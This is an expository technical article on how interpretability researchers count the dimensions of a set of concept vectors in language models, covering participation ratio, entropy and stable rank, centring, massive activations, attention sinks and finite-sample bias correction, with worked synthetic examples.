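# Estimating how many dimensions a learned set of concepts has: variance counts, random matrix thresholds, parallel analysis and intrinsic dimension

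## What is counted when a set of concepts is said to have k dimensions?

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers and predicts the next piece of text from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, look among those numbers for directions that correspond to human concepts, such as anger, honesty or the persona of a pirate. After finding a few dozen or a few hundred directions, they often ask how many of them are independent. The published answers tend to be small, such as a couple of main axes for emotions or a handful for personas. The counting methods are mostly older than language models and come from statistics, psychology and neuroscience. They often disagree on the same data, largely because they count different things.

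### From activations to a concept matrix

A language model splits text into small units called tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. After any layer, the network's state at one token is a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, which is a point in a space with d axes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, d is 4,096 (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2025).

A concept vector is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. They usually compute it as a difference of means. They average the activations over texts that express the concept, do the same for texts that express its opposite, and subtract the second average from the first: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Features the two groups share, such as language, genre and grammar, cancel to the extent that the groups match. *Detecting the Disturbance* does this with 20 positive and 20 negative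 examples per concept. For concrete nouns such as "dust", it uses a variant that takes less work, subtracting the average activation for 50 unrelated baseline words from the activation for the word.

The largest collection of this kind so far is probably the one in *From Stories to Features* by Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026). They defined 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, and had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. They treat the pair as the unit because the same concept paired with a different opposite gives a different direction.

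Each concept vector is an estimate, and a poor one when it is built from few texts. When Scherbakov and colleagues built the same vector twice from separate batches of eight stories per side, the two versions had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). If the errors in the two versions are independent, the cosine is roughly the share of the vector's squared length that is not error, so error makes up more than half the squared length of an eight-story vector. Averaging over 16 times as many stories should cut the squared error 16-fold and raise the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93, which is the range they measured at 128 stories. Vectors built from two halves of the full set have a cosine of 0.99.

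Stacking n concept vectors as rows gives a matrix X with n rows and d columns. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses eight "reasoning personas" (planner, solver, verifier and so on), so X has eight rows.

In a matrix of activations over many inputs, each row belongs to a text or token from a corpus that represents a population of texts, and running more text adds more rows. The rows of a concept matrix instead come from a list that somebody wrote. Herrmann and colleagues took their eight concepts from a theory of how people solve problems. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a language model to help draw up 275 character roles and ended with 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the network. It is not obvious what population of concepts these lists sample, if any. The contrast texts are also a choice, and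 Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that changing the model that writes them shifts concept directions by more than the alignments they were trying to measure.

The number of rows, n, is often smaller than d, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, and much of what follows depends on the ratio c = d/n.

### Covariance and principal components

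Four invented concept vectors with two coordinates each are enough to show the calculation.

| Concept | Raw vector | Centred vector |
|---|---|---|
| joy | (9, −3) | (3, 3) |
| grief | (3, −9) | (−3, −3) |
| surprise | (7, −7) | (1, −1) |
| calm | (5, −5) | (−1, 1) |

Centring means subtracting the average row, here (6, −6), from every row. The sample covariance matrix is then S = X'X/n, where X' is X with rows and columns swapped. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates, both (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and its off-diagonal entries are their covariance, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4.

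An eigenvector of S is a direction that S stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying S by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying S by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back, with eigenvalue 1. These are the principal directions of the data. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set out, the unit vector a along which the data vary most has to satisfy Sa = λa, and λ is then the variance along it. The next eigenvector does the same job among the directions at right angles to the ones already found. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, here 10, so the leading component holds 90% of it. (Some papers work with singular values, the square roots of n times these eigenvalues, and get different counts from them.)

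In the toy table, the leading direction separates joy from grief and the other separates surprise from calm, which suggests the names valence and arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) applies the same steps to real emotion vectors. At one early layer, the leading component correlates at 0.89 with the model's own valence scores for the emotion words. Arousal is spread over several of the later components.

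The toy table also shows that the choice of rows can change the number of dimensions. Suppose a researcher adds eight near-synonyms of surprise and eight of calm, each with the same vector as the original. The table now has 20 rows and the same mean. The summed squares come to 36 along each direction, so both eigenvalues are 1.8. The concept set was nearly one-dimensional and is now evenly two-dimensional, although the network has not changed. Real lists do contain near-synonyms. In the collection of Scherbakov and colleagues, warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.94 with empathy versus indifference.

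Leaving out the centring changes the answer in another way. The matrix X'X/n of the four raw vectors has an eigenvalue of 73 along (1, −1) and 9 along (1, 1). The leading direction now points from the origin to the average row, and the contrast between joy and grief has dropped from 90% of the total to 11%. Activations do sit far from the origin. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes each activation as a component common to all words plus one specific to the word, and subtracts the average over 100 baseline words to remove the common component. Centring a set of concept vectors removes any baseline that was subtracted from all of them, so the choice of baseline words then has no effect.

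The case for centring is weaker for concept–antagonist pairs, because which side of a pair counts as positive is a matter of labelling. Swapping the sides flips the sign of a row, which leaves the uncentred X'X unchanged but moves the average row and so changes the centred result. Scherbakov and colleagues describe no centring step. Their leading direction, which holds about 24% of the total, closely follows the average of all their vectors, so centring would probably have removed much of it.

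### Why n centred rows span at most n − 1 dimensions

After centring, the n rows add up to zero, so each row is minus the sum of the others. The n points therefore span at most n − 1 dimensions, however many coordinates each has, just as two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a genomics data set with 59 rows and 21,225 columns. After centring, data of that shape can have at most 58 non-zero eigenvalues. Without centring, the limit is n.

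A set of eleven concepts in a network with 4,096 coordinates has at most ten dimensions after centring, whatever the network has learned. A claim that a set is low-dimensional should therefore be judged against the number of concepts, n, and usually not against the number of coordinates, d. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports principal components for 30 sets of six emotion vectors each. The top two components hold more than half of the variance in every set and at least 60% in 25 of them. But six centred vectors allow only five components, and six unrelated vectors, orthogonal and of equal length, would divide their variance equally among those five, so any two would hold 40%. The emotion vectors are more concentrated than that, but by less than a comparison with thousands of coordinates would suggest.

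### Four quantities under one name

Four different quantities go by the name of dimensionality.

Exact rank is the number of directions with any variance at all. This is the standard meaning of dimension in linear algebra, but it is almost useless for estimated vectors. For example, if 100 concepts lie in a plane and each vector picks up a tiny independent error, the rank of the centred matrix rises from 2 to 99.

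Dimensions can also be counted by how evenly variance is spread over directions. Indices such as the participation ratio and the stable rank turn the list of eigenvalues into one number, usually not a whole one, that is large when the variance is even and near 1 when a single direction dominates. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, defines this kind of quantity as the number of equal, perpendicular dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. It does not separate signal from noise or describe a shape. He gives the example of a cigar-like ellipsoid that has variance along all three axes and an effective dimensionality of exactly 2, although it looks nothing like a flat disc. The same limitation applies to the results of Herrmann and colleagues, who obtained effective ranks between 1.85 and 3.74 for their eight personas and concluded that the vectors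 occupy a lower-dimensional subspace. These values show that the variance is unequal, but all eight vectors could still be linearly independent.

Counting the directions above noise assumes that each row is a mixture of k real directions plus random error, where k is an unknown whole number. A weak but real direction counts as much as a dominant one, though it would barely affect an index of spread. The difficulty is determining how large an eigenvalue noise alone could produce, which depends on n, d and the size of the error.

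Finally, intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a surface that may be curved. A mountain road has an intrinsic dimension of one because the distance travelled along it is enough to give your position, even though the road bends through all three dimensions of space.

The terms used in the literature do not match these distinctions. Del Giudice uses "intrinsic dimensionality" for both the number of components an analyst decides to retain and the dimension of a curved surface. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, reserve the term for the dimension of the curved surface and use "embedding dimensionality" for the number of straight axes that capture a given fraction of the structured activity, often 80% of the variance. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026),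 in *MAXBENCH*, compare straight and curved representations of concepts such as animals and years, and note that the right dimension for a concept is generally not known beforehand.

Even for a single quantity and a single matrix, there are several ways to count dimensions, and they give different numbers. For their 1,036 vectors in the model Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues report 10.3 effective directions by participation ratio, but four directions hold half of the total and 46 are needed for 90%. They rightly add that 10.3 does not mark a cutoff at ten.

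### Days of the week: two dimensions or one?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. In an idealised version, seven points lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1. Their average is the centre, and the variance along any axis in the plane of the circle is exactly 1/2. The covariance matrix therefore has two equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, so the exact rank is 2, the variance spreads over two directions, and with little noise two directions stand above it. Yet the angle alone is enough to locate any point on the circle, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1.

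Both answers are correct, and they can differ by much more than this because a ring need not be flat. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from the cells that track head direction in mice, where the activity forms a ring that has one intrinsic dimension but twists through many more than two linear dimensions.

The intrinsic count of 1 assumes that the days of the week lie on a continuous curve. Seven averages cannot establish this, because a circle can also be drawn through seven isolated points, which have dimension zero. Engels and colleagues reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifting a day's representation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and disagreed. Clock times moved the points by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle,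 while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far. Pushing an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model then predicted. They interpret the days as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. For this best-known circular concept, the linear count of 2 is therefore better supported than the intrinsic count of 1.

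### A data set with a known answer

With real concept vectors nobody knows the true number, so a disagreement between methods does not show which of them is wrong. A synthetic data set gets around this. The one used from here on has n = 200 concept vectors in d = 800 coordinates, so c = 4. Every coordinate of every vector contains independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. On top of the noise, the vectors vary along five fixed directions at right angles to one another:

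x = √99 z₁u₁ + √19 z₂u₂ + √5 z₃u₃ + √2.5 z₄u₄ + z₅u₅ + noise.

Here u₁ to u₅ are unit vectors along the five directions, and z₁ to z₅ are independent standard normal numbers, drawn again for each row. The total variances along the five directions, signal plus noise, are 100, 20, 6, 3.5 and 2. The other 795 directions each have variance 1.

The analyst knows that the mean is zero and so does not centre the data, which leaves the sample covariance matrix with 200 non-zero eigenvalues instead of 199. The total variance is 926.5, of which the five directions account for 131.5, or 14%. Most of the variance in this data set is noise, even though its strongest direction has a hundred times the variance of a noise direction.

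The example is easier than real data in two ways. Its rows are random draws from one population, whereas a researcher's list of concepts is not a random sample. Its noise is also the same in every direction, while real errors are larger in some directions than in others. Scherbakov and colleagues found that Mandarin stories displace the concept vectors, and that a single shared direction accounts for 18 to 25% of the variation in those displacements. Success on the synthetic set is therefore only a minimum requirement for trusting a method on real data. The true number of signal directions is five, and each method below estimates it from the same 200 rows.

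## Over how many directions is the variance spread?

Indices of spread use the share of the variance along each direction. For eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the share along direction i is pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ. The shares add up to 1, as probabilities do.

### One family of indices

The participation ratio (PR) is 1/Σpᵢ², or (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². If k directions share the variance equally, each pᵢ is 1/k, the squares add up to 1/k, and the PR is k. In *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020) write the PR as the squared trace of the covariance matrix divided by the trace of its square, so it can be computed without finding the eigenvalues.

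The stable rank is 1/p₁, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. The entropy rank is exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Like the PR, both equal k when k directions have equal shares, so the indices differ only when the shares are unequal. In the toy table of joy, grief, surprise and calm, the shares were 0.9 and 0.1, which give an exact rank of 2, an entropy rank of 1.38, a PR of 1.22 and a stable rank of 1.11.

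Del Giudice points out that all of these come from one formula, which ecologists have long used to count the effective number of species in a habitat:

N_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Setting q = 0 counts the non-zero shares, which is the exact rank. The limit as q approaches 1 is the entropy rank, q = 2 is the PR, and the limit as q goes to infinity is the stable rank. Smirnov, Kononov and colleagues (2026), in *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure*, use the fact that N_q can never increase as q grows. Therefore

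rank ≥ entropy rank ≥ PR ≥ stable rank.

Each index is the reciprocal of an average of the shares, with each share weighted by itself. The harmonic mean gives the rank, the geometric mean gives the entropy rank, the arithmetic mean gives the PR, and the maximum gives the stable rank. These averages are always in ascending order, so their reciprocals are in descending order. The PR also cannot exceed the square of the stable rank, because Σpᵢ² is at least p₁².

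Small eigenvalues count less as the order q increases. Del Giudice compares the spectra (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0). The stable rank is 2 for both, but the PR rises from 2 to 2.67 and the entropy rank from 2 to 2.83. He recommends the entropy rank for general use and the PR as a cautious lower figure, and considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes.

Many papers instead report how many components hold 70% or 90% of the variance. This count is not part of the family, and the ordering above does not limit it. Del Giudice calls such cut-offs arbitrary, and Recanatesi and colleagues prefer the PR for the same reason. The PR avoids a threshold, but squaring the shares is also a choice, and order 1 or order 3 would give different numbers.

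### What the indices give for the synthetic data

The population spectrum of the running example is 100, 20, 6, 3.5, 2 and then 795 ones. The eigenvalues add up to 926.5 and their squares to 11,247.25, so the PR is 926.5²/11,247.25, or about 76. The stable rank is 926.5/100, or about 9.3. The second row of the table repeats the calculation after subtracting the noise variance of 1 from every eigenvalue, which leaves 99, 19, 5, 2.5 and 1.

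| Spectrum | Rank | Entropy rank | PR | Stable rank | Directions for 70% | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal plus noise | 800 | 519 | 76 | 9.3 | 523 | 708 |
| Signal only | 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1 | 2 |

(These are population values. A sample of 200 rows gives lower ones for the first row, if only because it has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues.)

The only entry in the table equal to 5, the number of real directions, is the exact rank of the noise-free spectrum. The PR of 76 measures how widely the total variance spreads, and most of that variance is noise. The PR of 1.6 measures the spread of the signal alone, most of which lies along one direction. An index of spread does not count the real directions. If the three weakest disappeared into the noise, the PR of the full spectrum would fall only from 76.3 to 75.3.

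The PR of 76 depends on the noise as well as the signal. The first direction contributes 89% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, so the PR depends almost entirely on the largest eigenvalue and the total. Appending another 800 coordinates of pure noise would raise the total, increasing the PR to 247 and the stable rank to 17 without any change in the concepts. Smirnov and colleagues prove that when noise adds the same variance in every direction, the entropy rank also rises with the noise until it approaches the number of coordinates. A high value can therefore result from rich structure in the concepts or from bad measurement.

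Subtracting the noise is easy here because its variance is known. Psychologists correct for measurement error in a similar way, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In Del Giudice's example, a correlation of 0.30 between measures with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 becomes 0.40. He notes that the corrected dimensionality describes a hypothetical data set without measurement error. For concept vectors, we could estimate the reliabilities by comparing versions built from separate batches of text, but the corrected dimensionality would be only as accurate as those estimates.

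### Eigenvalues or singular values?

The entropy rank has two incompatible definitions. The version that Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli published in 2007, as given in *OpticalRec* (2026), computes shares from the singular values of the data matrix, σᵢ/Σσⱼ. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are proportional to the squares of these singular values, so the unsquared shares are more even and give a higher rank, 782 instead of 519 for the running example. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), a catalogue of effective ranks, gives the unsquared definition and mentions the squared one as an alternative.

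The unsquared version is common in machine learning because of *RankMe* (2022), which uses it to predict how well networks trained without labels will perform on later tasks. *RankMe* found a correlation of 0.99 between its index and an ordinary rank count that ignores very small singular values. That fits the running example, where the unsquared index is 782 out of 800, close to the exact rank.

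On the same matrix, the unsquared entropy rank is never smaller than the squared one, so it comes just below the exact rank in the ordering. The ordering can fail when a comparison mixes conventions. In the running example, the PR of the singular values is 717, above the eigenvalues' entropy rank of 519. Preparing the matrices differently can also reverse the order. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal networks, reports two entropy ranks. One uses the unsquared singular values of the raw matrix, following the code released with *RankMe*, and the other uses the squared singular values after centring and standardising every coordinate. Smirnov and colleagues, however, describe *RankMe* as an entropy rank of the covariance.

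The stable rank similarly depends on which matrix is used. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines it as the sum of a matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. For the data matrix X, this is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is 9.3 in the population version of the example. For the covariance matrix itself, the definition squares the eigenvalues and gives 11,247/10,000, or 1.1. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) calls the first quantity the "intrinsic dimension" of the covariance matrix, a usage unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of curved surfaces.

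### What one dominant direction does

Suppose every row of the running example also contains the same offset, 3.5 in each of the 800 coordinates, and the analyst forgets to subtract it. If the offset is at right angles to the five signal directions, it adds 800 × 3.5² = 9,800 to one eigenvalue. The table shows the effects of this and two other changes to a single direction.

| Change to the population spectrum | Entropy rank, singular values | Entropy rank | PR | Stable rank | Directions for 90% |
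|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 782 | 519 | 76 | 9.3 | 708 |
| Common offset left in | 535 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| One pure-noise coordinate multiplied by 30 | 719 | 48 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 618 |
| Strongest signal direction removed | 795 | 753 | 548 | 41 | 717 |

With the offset left in, the data look nearly one-dimensional by every index based on squared singular values, although the five signal directions are as strong as before. Removing the strongest signal direction raises the PR sevenfold, even though the data lose a dimension.

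Offsets of this kind are common in language models. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, measured one in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. In a deep layer, the cosine between the average activation and the leading direction of the uncentred data was close to 0.99, and the activations of nearly all tokens had projections of the same sign onto that direction. The offset grew during training, and late in training it accounted for a median of about 95% of the squared size of the largest individual activations in deep layers.

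*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers do not consistently subtract the mean when they work with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features. The word "centred" is also ambiguous. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes subtracting the average over inputs from subtracting, for each input, the average over its neurons. For a concept matrix, subtracting the average over concepts removes the average concept vector, but subtracting the average of each vector's own coordinates leaves most offsets shared by the concepts in place.

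Centring does not help when a single row is enormous. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a pattern found in every model examined so far: a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and barely change from one input to another. They occur mostly at one token position, usually the first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a token forces the data towards one dimension. Let M be the squared length of the giant row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the largest sum of the rows' squared projections onto any one direction. It is therefore at least the sum along the giant row's direction, which is M + αR, where α is the share of R that lies along that direction. The stable rank is then at most (M + R)/(M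 + αR), which approaches 1 as M grows.

They also tested the explanation in Llama 3 8B by removing one early component's contribution to the first token, which kept that token's activation at an ordinary size. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers, where it normally falls to 0.02.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, computed the PR and entropy rank of centred activations in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the middle layers of all eight, the variance lay in essentially one direction. They suggest that these layers distil the input into abstract, compact signals, but a first token with a giant activation would produce the same figures, and subtracting the mean would not remove this effect.

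Chakraborty and colleagues checked for outlying coordinates. The largest one held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five held 19%. Capping those five at three standard deviations left the ranking of the models unchanged for both indices. This is reassuring about comparisons between models, but the index values themselves could have changed a lot without altering the ranking.

Taking a difference of means partly protects concept vectors from unusually large coordinates, because it cancels whatever is identical in the two groups of texts. But if a coordinate is a thousand times larger than the others and differs by 1% between the groups, it still leaves a difference ten times the size of a typical activation.

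### Attention sinks as spectral spikes

Giant first tokens tend to occur together with attention sinks. At each layer, a language model adds to every token a weighted average of content from that token and earlier ones. The weights, called attention, must sum to 1, so some tokens must receive weight even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of the weight often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

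Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, worked out how a heavily attended token affects the spectrum. Let A be the matrix of attention weights, with one row for each receiving token. If the content of the tokens were independent noise, the covariance between positions in the output would be proportional to AA', a sum of one rank-one matrix per source token. A heavily attended token contributes a large term to this sum, which produces an isolated large eigenvalue.

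They then examined a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. After the attention step, this model applies a gate, which is a learned set of multipliers between 0 and 1. Using 16 passages of 512 tokens, they compared the output just before and just after the gate, with every coordinate centred and standardised. The gate lowered the largest eigenvalue and the share of variance in eigenvalues too large to come from pure noise, and it raised the entropy rank. Directions closely aligned with a sink kept 74% of their standardised variance, while weakly aligned directions kept 94.5%.

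So the way attention handles one uninformative token can considerably change the effective rank of activations. In a separate pair of smaller models, trained with and without the gate, Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers predicted the next token about equally well from either model's activations. The model with a strong sink had apparently lost little that a linear classifier could use. These results concern activations across token positions, but researchers average the same activations to build concept vectors.

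### Rescaling coordinates and normalising vectors

Multiplying each coordinate by its own non-zero constant leaves the exact rank unchanged, because this multiplies the data by an invertible matrix. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* notes that such rescaling can drastically change the stable rank, and the same is true of the rest of the family. In the third row of the last table, for example, multiplying a signal-free coordinate by 30 lowers the PR from 76 to 4.1.

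Standardising every coordinate to variance 1 prevents this, but it can also erase the signal. If the five directions of the running example each coincide with one coordinate, standardising makes all 800 eigenvalues equal to 1, and every index in the family becomes 800. If each direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates, every coordinate has a variance of 1.16, so standardising rescales them all equally and changes none of the indices. Del Giudice advises standardising when the scales are arbitrary, as with questionnaire items, and otherwise deciding whether the larger variances should count for more. The coordinates of an activation vector share a unit, which is a reason not to standardise them, but massive activations may still justify it.

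Some papers compute a "participation ratio" directly from the coordinates. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses the sum of squared activations in each coordinate in place of the eigenvalues. This measures how evenly a network uses its coordinates. In the running example, it would be 76 if the signal directions coincided with coordinates and 800 if they were spread evenly over the coordinates, although the eigenvalues are the same in both cases.

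Normalising changes the rows instead of the columns. Without it, long concept vectors dominate. With it, a short vector that consists mostly of estimation error counts as much as a long and accurate one. For n vectors of length 1, without centring, the PR depends only on the angles between them:

PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)r²),

where r² is the average squared cosine over all pairs. Smirnov and colleagues prove this for correlations between coordinates, and the same algebra works for cosines between concept vectors. With many vectors the PR is close to 1/r², so a modest overlap is enough to make it small. For 1,036 vectors of equal length, a typical cosine of only 0.31 gives a PR of about 10, the value that Scherbakov and colleagues reported for their collection.

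### Eight persona vectors

Herrmann and colleagues obtained effective ranks of 1.85 to 3.74 for eight reasoning personas by computing participation ratios from squared singular values. They do not describe centring or normalising the vectors, so the largest possible value is 8. They also report the average angular distance between the vectors, defined as 1 minus the absolute cosine, which allows a check on the effective ranks. If the vectors had equal lengths, the formula above would set an upper limit on the PR for a given average cosine.

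| Model | Layer | Average absolute cosine | Reported PR | Highest PR for equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 0.27 | 3.74 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | 0.48 | 2.83 | 3.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 0.42 | 2.68 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | 0.55 | 1.85 | 2.6 |

Much of the drop below 8 therefore reflects real overlap between the vectors. Some pairs of personas, such as solver and verifier, are much closer than others, which lowers the PR further. Unequal vector lengths may also lower it. The differences between the models are harder to interpret because the vectors come from layers at very different depths. Herrmann and colleagues had selected these layers in an earlier steering experiment.

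Personas that overlap can still differ in more than two or three ways. Eight vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.5 have an uncentred PR of 8/(1 + 7 × 0.25), or 2.9, which is in the middle of the reported range. Subtracting their average leaves seven equal eigenvalues and a PR of 7, the maximum for eight centred rows, so the low figure came entirely from a component all eight shared. Unequal lengths can produce the same figure without any overlap, since eight orthogonal vectors also have an uncentred PR of 2.9 if one is three times as long as the rest.

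The real vectors are less regular than either example, and the published distances ignore the sign of the cosines, so we cannot tell from them how large the common component is. We have good reason to expect one, though, because Herrmann and colleagues built all eight vectors from the same prompt template, which they acknowledge could by itself lower the effective rank. Reporting the PR of the centred vectors, with and without normalising them, would show how much of the effect remains.

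## How does the number of samples change the answer?

In the running example, the population has a participation ratio (PR) of 76, but an analyst has only 200 rows sampled from it, and their PR is about 55. With 50 rows it would be about 30, and with 2,000 about 74. Two researchers who study the same network with concept lists of different lengths should therefore expect different answers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chanwoo Chun, Abdulkadir Canatar, SueYeon Chung and Daniel Lee, ICLR 2026) gives a formula for the shortfall and a way to remove most of it.

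### How rows and columns limit the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues mainly had brain recordings in mind. An experimenter shows an animal P images out of all possible images and records Q neurons out of the many in a brain region, so both the rows and the columns of the data matrix are samples. Let PR be the value for unlimited images and neurons, and PR_naive the value computed from the recorded matrix. Then, approximately,

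1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR.

The three quantities combine like electrical resistances in parallel, so the result is always smaller than the smallest of them. A researcher with 40 images therefore cannot get a participation ratio (PR) above 40, however many dimensions the brain's responses have.

The approximation assumes that P, Q and PR are large, that all rows have the same length, and that all columns have the same length. When row lengths differ, 1/P becomes 1/(ψP), where ψ = (mean of r²)² / (mean of r⁴) and r is the length of a row. If half the concept vectors are three times as long as the other half, ψ is 0.61, and 200 rows cause as much bias as 122 rows of equal length. The same adjustment applies to columns.

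For a concept matrix, P is the number of concepts, n, and Q is the number of coordinates, d. Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's activations, so the columns are not a sample and the 1/Q term drops out. For the running example, this leaves 1/200 + 1/76.3, or about 1/55.

### Why repeated indices cause the bias

For data with mean zero, the PR can be written in terms of dot products between rows. The total variance is the average squared length of a row. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the average squared dot product of two rows drawn independently. So

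PR = (average of |x|²)² / average of (x·y)².

The usual calculation estimates the denominator by averaging the squared dot product over all n² pairs of rows, including the n pairs that match a row with itself. A row's squared dot product with itself is |x|⁴, which is usually far larger than the squared dot product of two different rows. In the running example, the average is about 11,247 for pairs of different rows and about 881,000 for self-pairs. Only 200 of the 40,000 pairs are self-pairs, but they raise the overall average to about 15,600, which lowers the PR from 76 to 55. Self-pairs also enter the numerator but change the result there by only about 0.01%.

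The correction leaves out the self-pairs. Every remaining pair consists of two independent rows, so its expected value is exactly the population quantity for any distribution of rows with finite averages. When the columns are also a sample, Chun and colleagues leave out the terms in which a column is paired with itself as well, which makes the numerator and the denominator each unbiased.

For concept vectors of length 1, correcting the uncentred PR by dropping the self-pairs changes it from n/(1 + (n − 1)r²) to 1/r², where r² is again the average squared cosine between different vectors. For eight vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5, this raises the PR from 2.9 to 4.

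When the mean of the data is unknown, subtracting the column averages puts a small part of every row into every other row, so the rows are no longer independent. Chun and colleagues instead build the centring into the formulas, as combinations of averages over two, three or four different rows. The method therefore needs at least four rows. It also needs the raw matrix, because centring the data beforehand breaks the correction, according to *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, the PyPI page for their software. The calculation takes about as long as the uncorrected one, because each sum over different rows can be computed as an ordinary sum minus the terms in which a row repeats, which avoids a slow loop over every set of four rows.

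### The bias and the uncertainty that remain

Dividing one unbiased estimate by another reintroduces a little bias. For example, if a denominator is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, its average is 1, but the average of its reciprocal is 1.04. To check for this effect in brain recordings, Chun and colleagues averaged the numerator and the denominator over many subsamples before dividing, then compared the result with the average of the individual ratios.

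They also derived approximate formulas for the bias and variance. The bias disappears when every row has the same average squared dot product with the rest of the population, as happens for points spread evenly over a sphere. The running example is far from this because its strongest direction accounts for most of the squared dot products. For its 200 rows, the formulas give an average estimate of about 78 instead of 76, with a standard deviation of 12. The bias of 2 is minor, but a single data set could easily give 65 or 90. Two hundred rows determine the variance along the strongest direction only to within about 10%, and rearranging the sums cannot improve that precision.

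### Tests on synthetic data, brains and a language model

In their synthetic test, Chun and colleagues gave each input and each neuron a random vector with 50 coordinates and used the dot product of the two as the neuron's response to that input, so the true PR is 50. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50, with a very small bias when there were very few inputs or very few neurons. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula predicts an uncorrected value of about 29.

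This is a favourable case because all 50 directions are equally strong. The noise variance was 0.2, compared with a signal variance of 50, so the test gives little evidence about noisy data.

Chun and colleagues also used four sets of recordings made while animals or people looked at natural images: calcium imaging of mouse primary visual cortex, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques (V4 and inferior temporal cortex), and functional MRI of human inferior temporal cortex. The true dimension of these responses is unknown, so they took subsamples of the images or of the recording sites and measured how quickly each estimate approached its value for the full data. The uncorrected PR rose with both sample sizes. Correcting only the rows made the estimate almost independent of the number of images but not of the number of sites, and correcting only the columns did the reverse.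 The estimate changed least with both corrections. A stable estimate can still be inaccurate, because the subsamples share whatever makes the full recording unrepresentative.

Finally, they passed 483 sentences in each of nine languages, from English to Kazakh, through a Llama 3 base model and recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token of each sentence. They computed the PR separately for each language and averaged the results. Only the inputs (rows) were a sample, not the neurons (columns), so, as expected, correcting the columns alone was no better than doing nothing, and correcting the rows alone worked as well as correcting both.

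The software corrects both by default, which is not quite right for a fully observed network. If the signal directions in the running example are spread evenly over the coordinates, the default estimate has a target value of 84 instead of 76. If each signal direction coincides with one coordinate, different columns are uncorrelated, so the expected denominator is zero and the estimate is meaningless. The row-corrected version avoids both problems.

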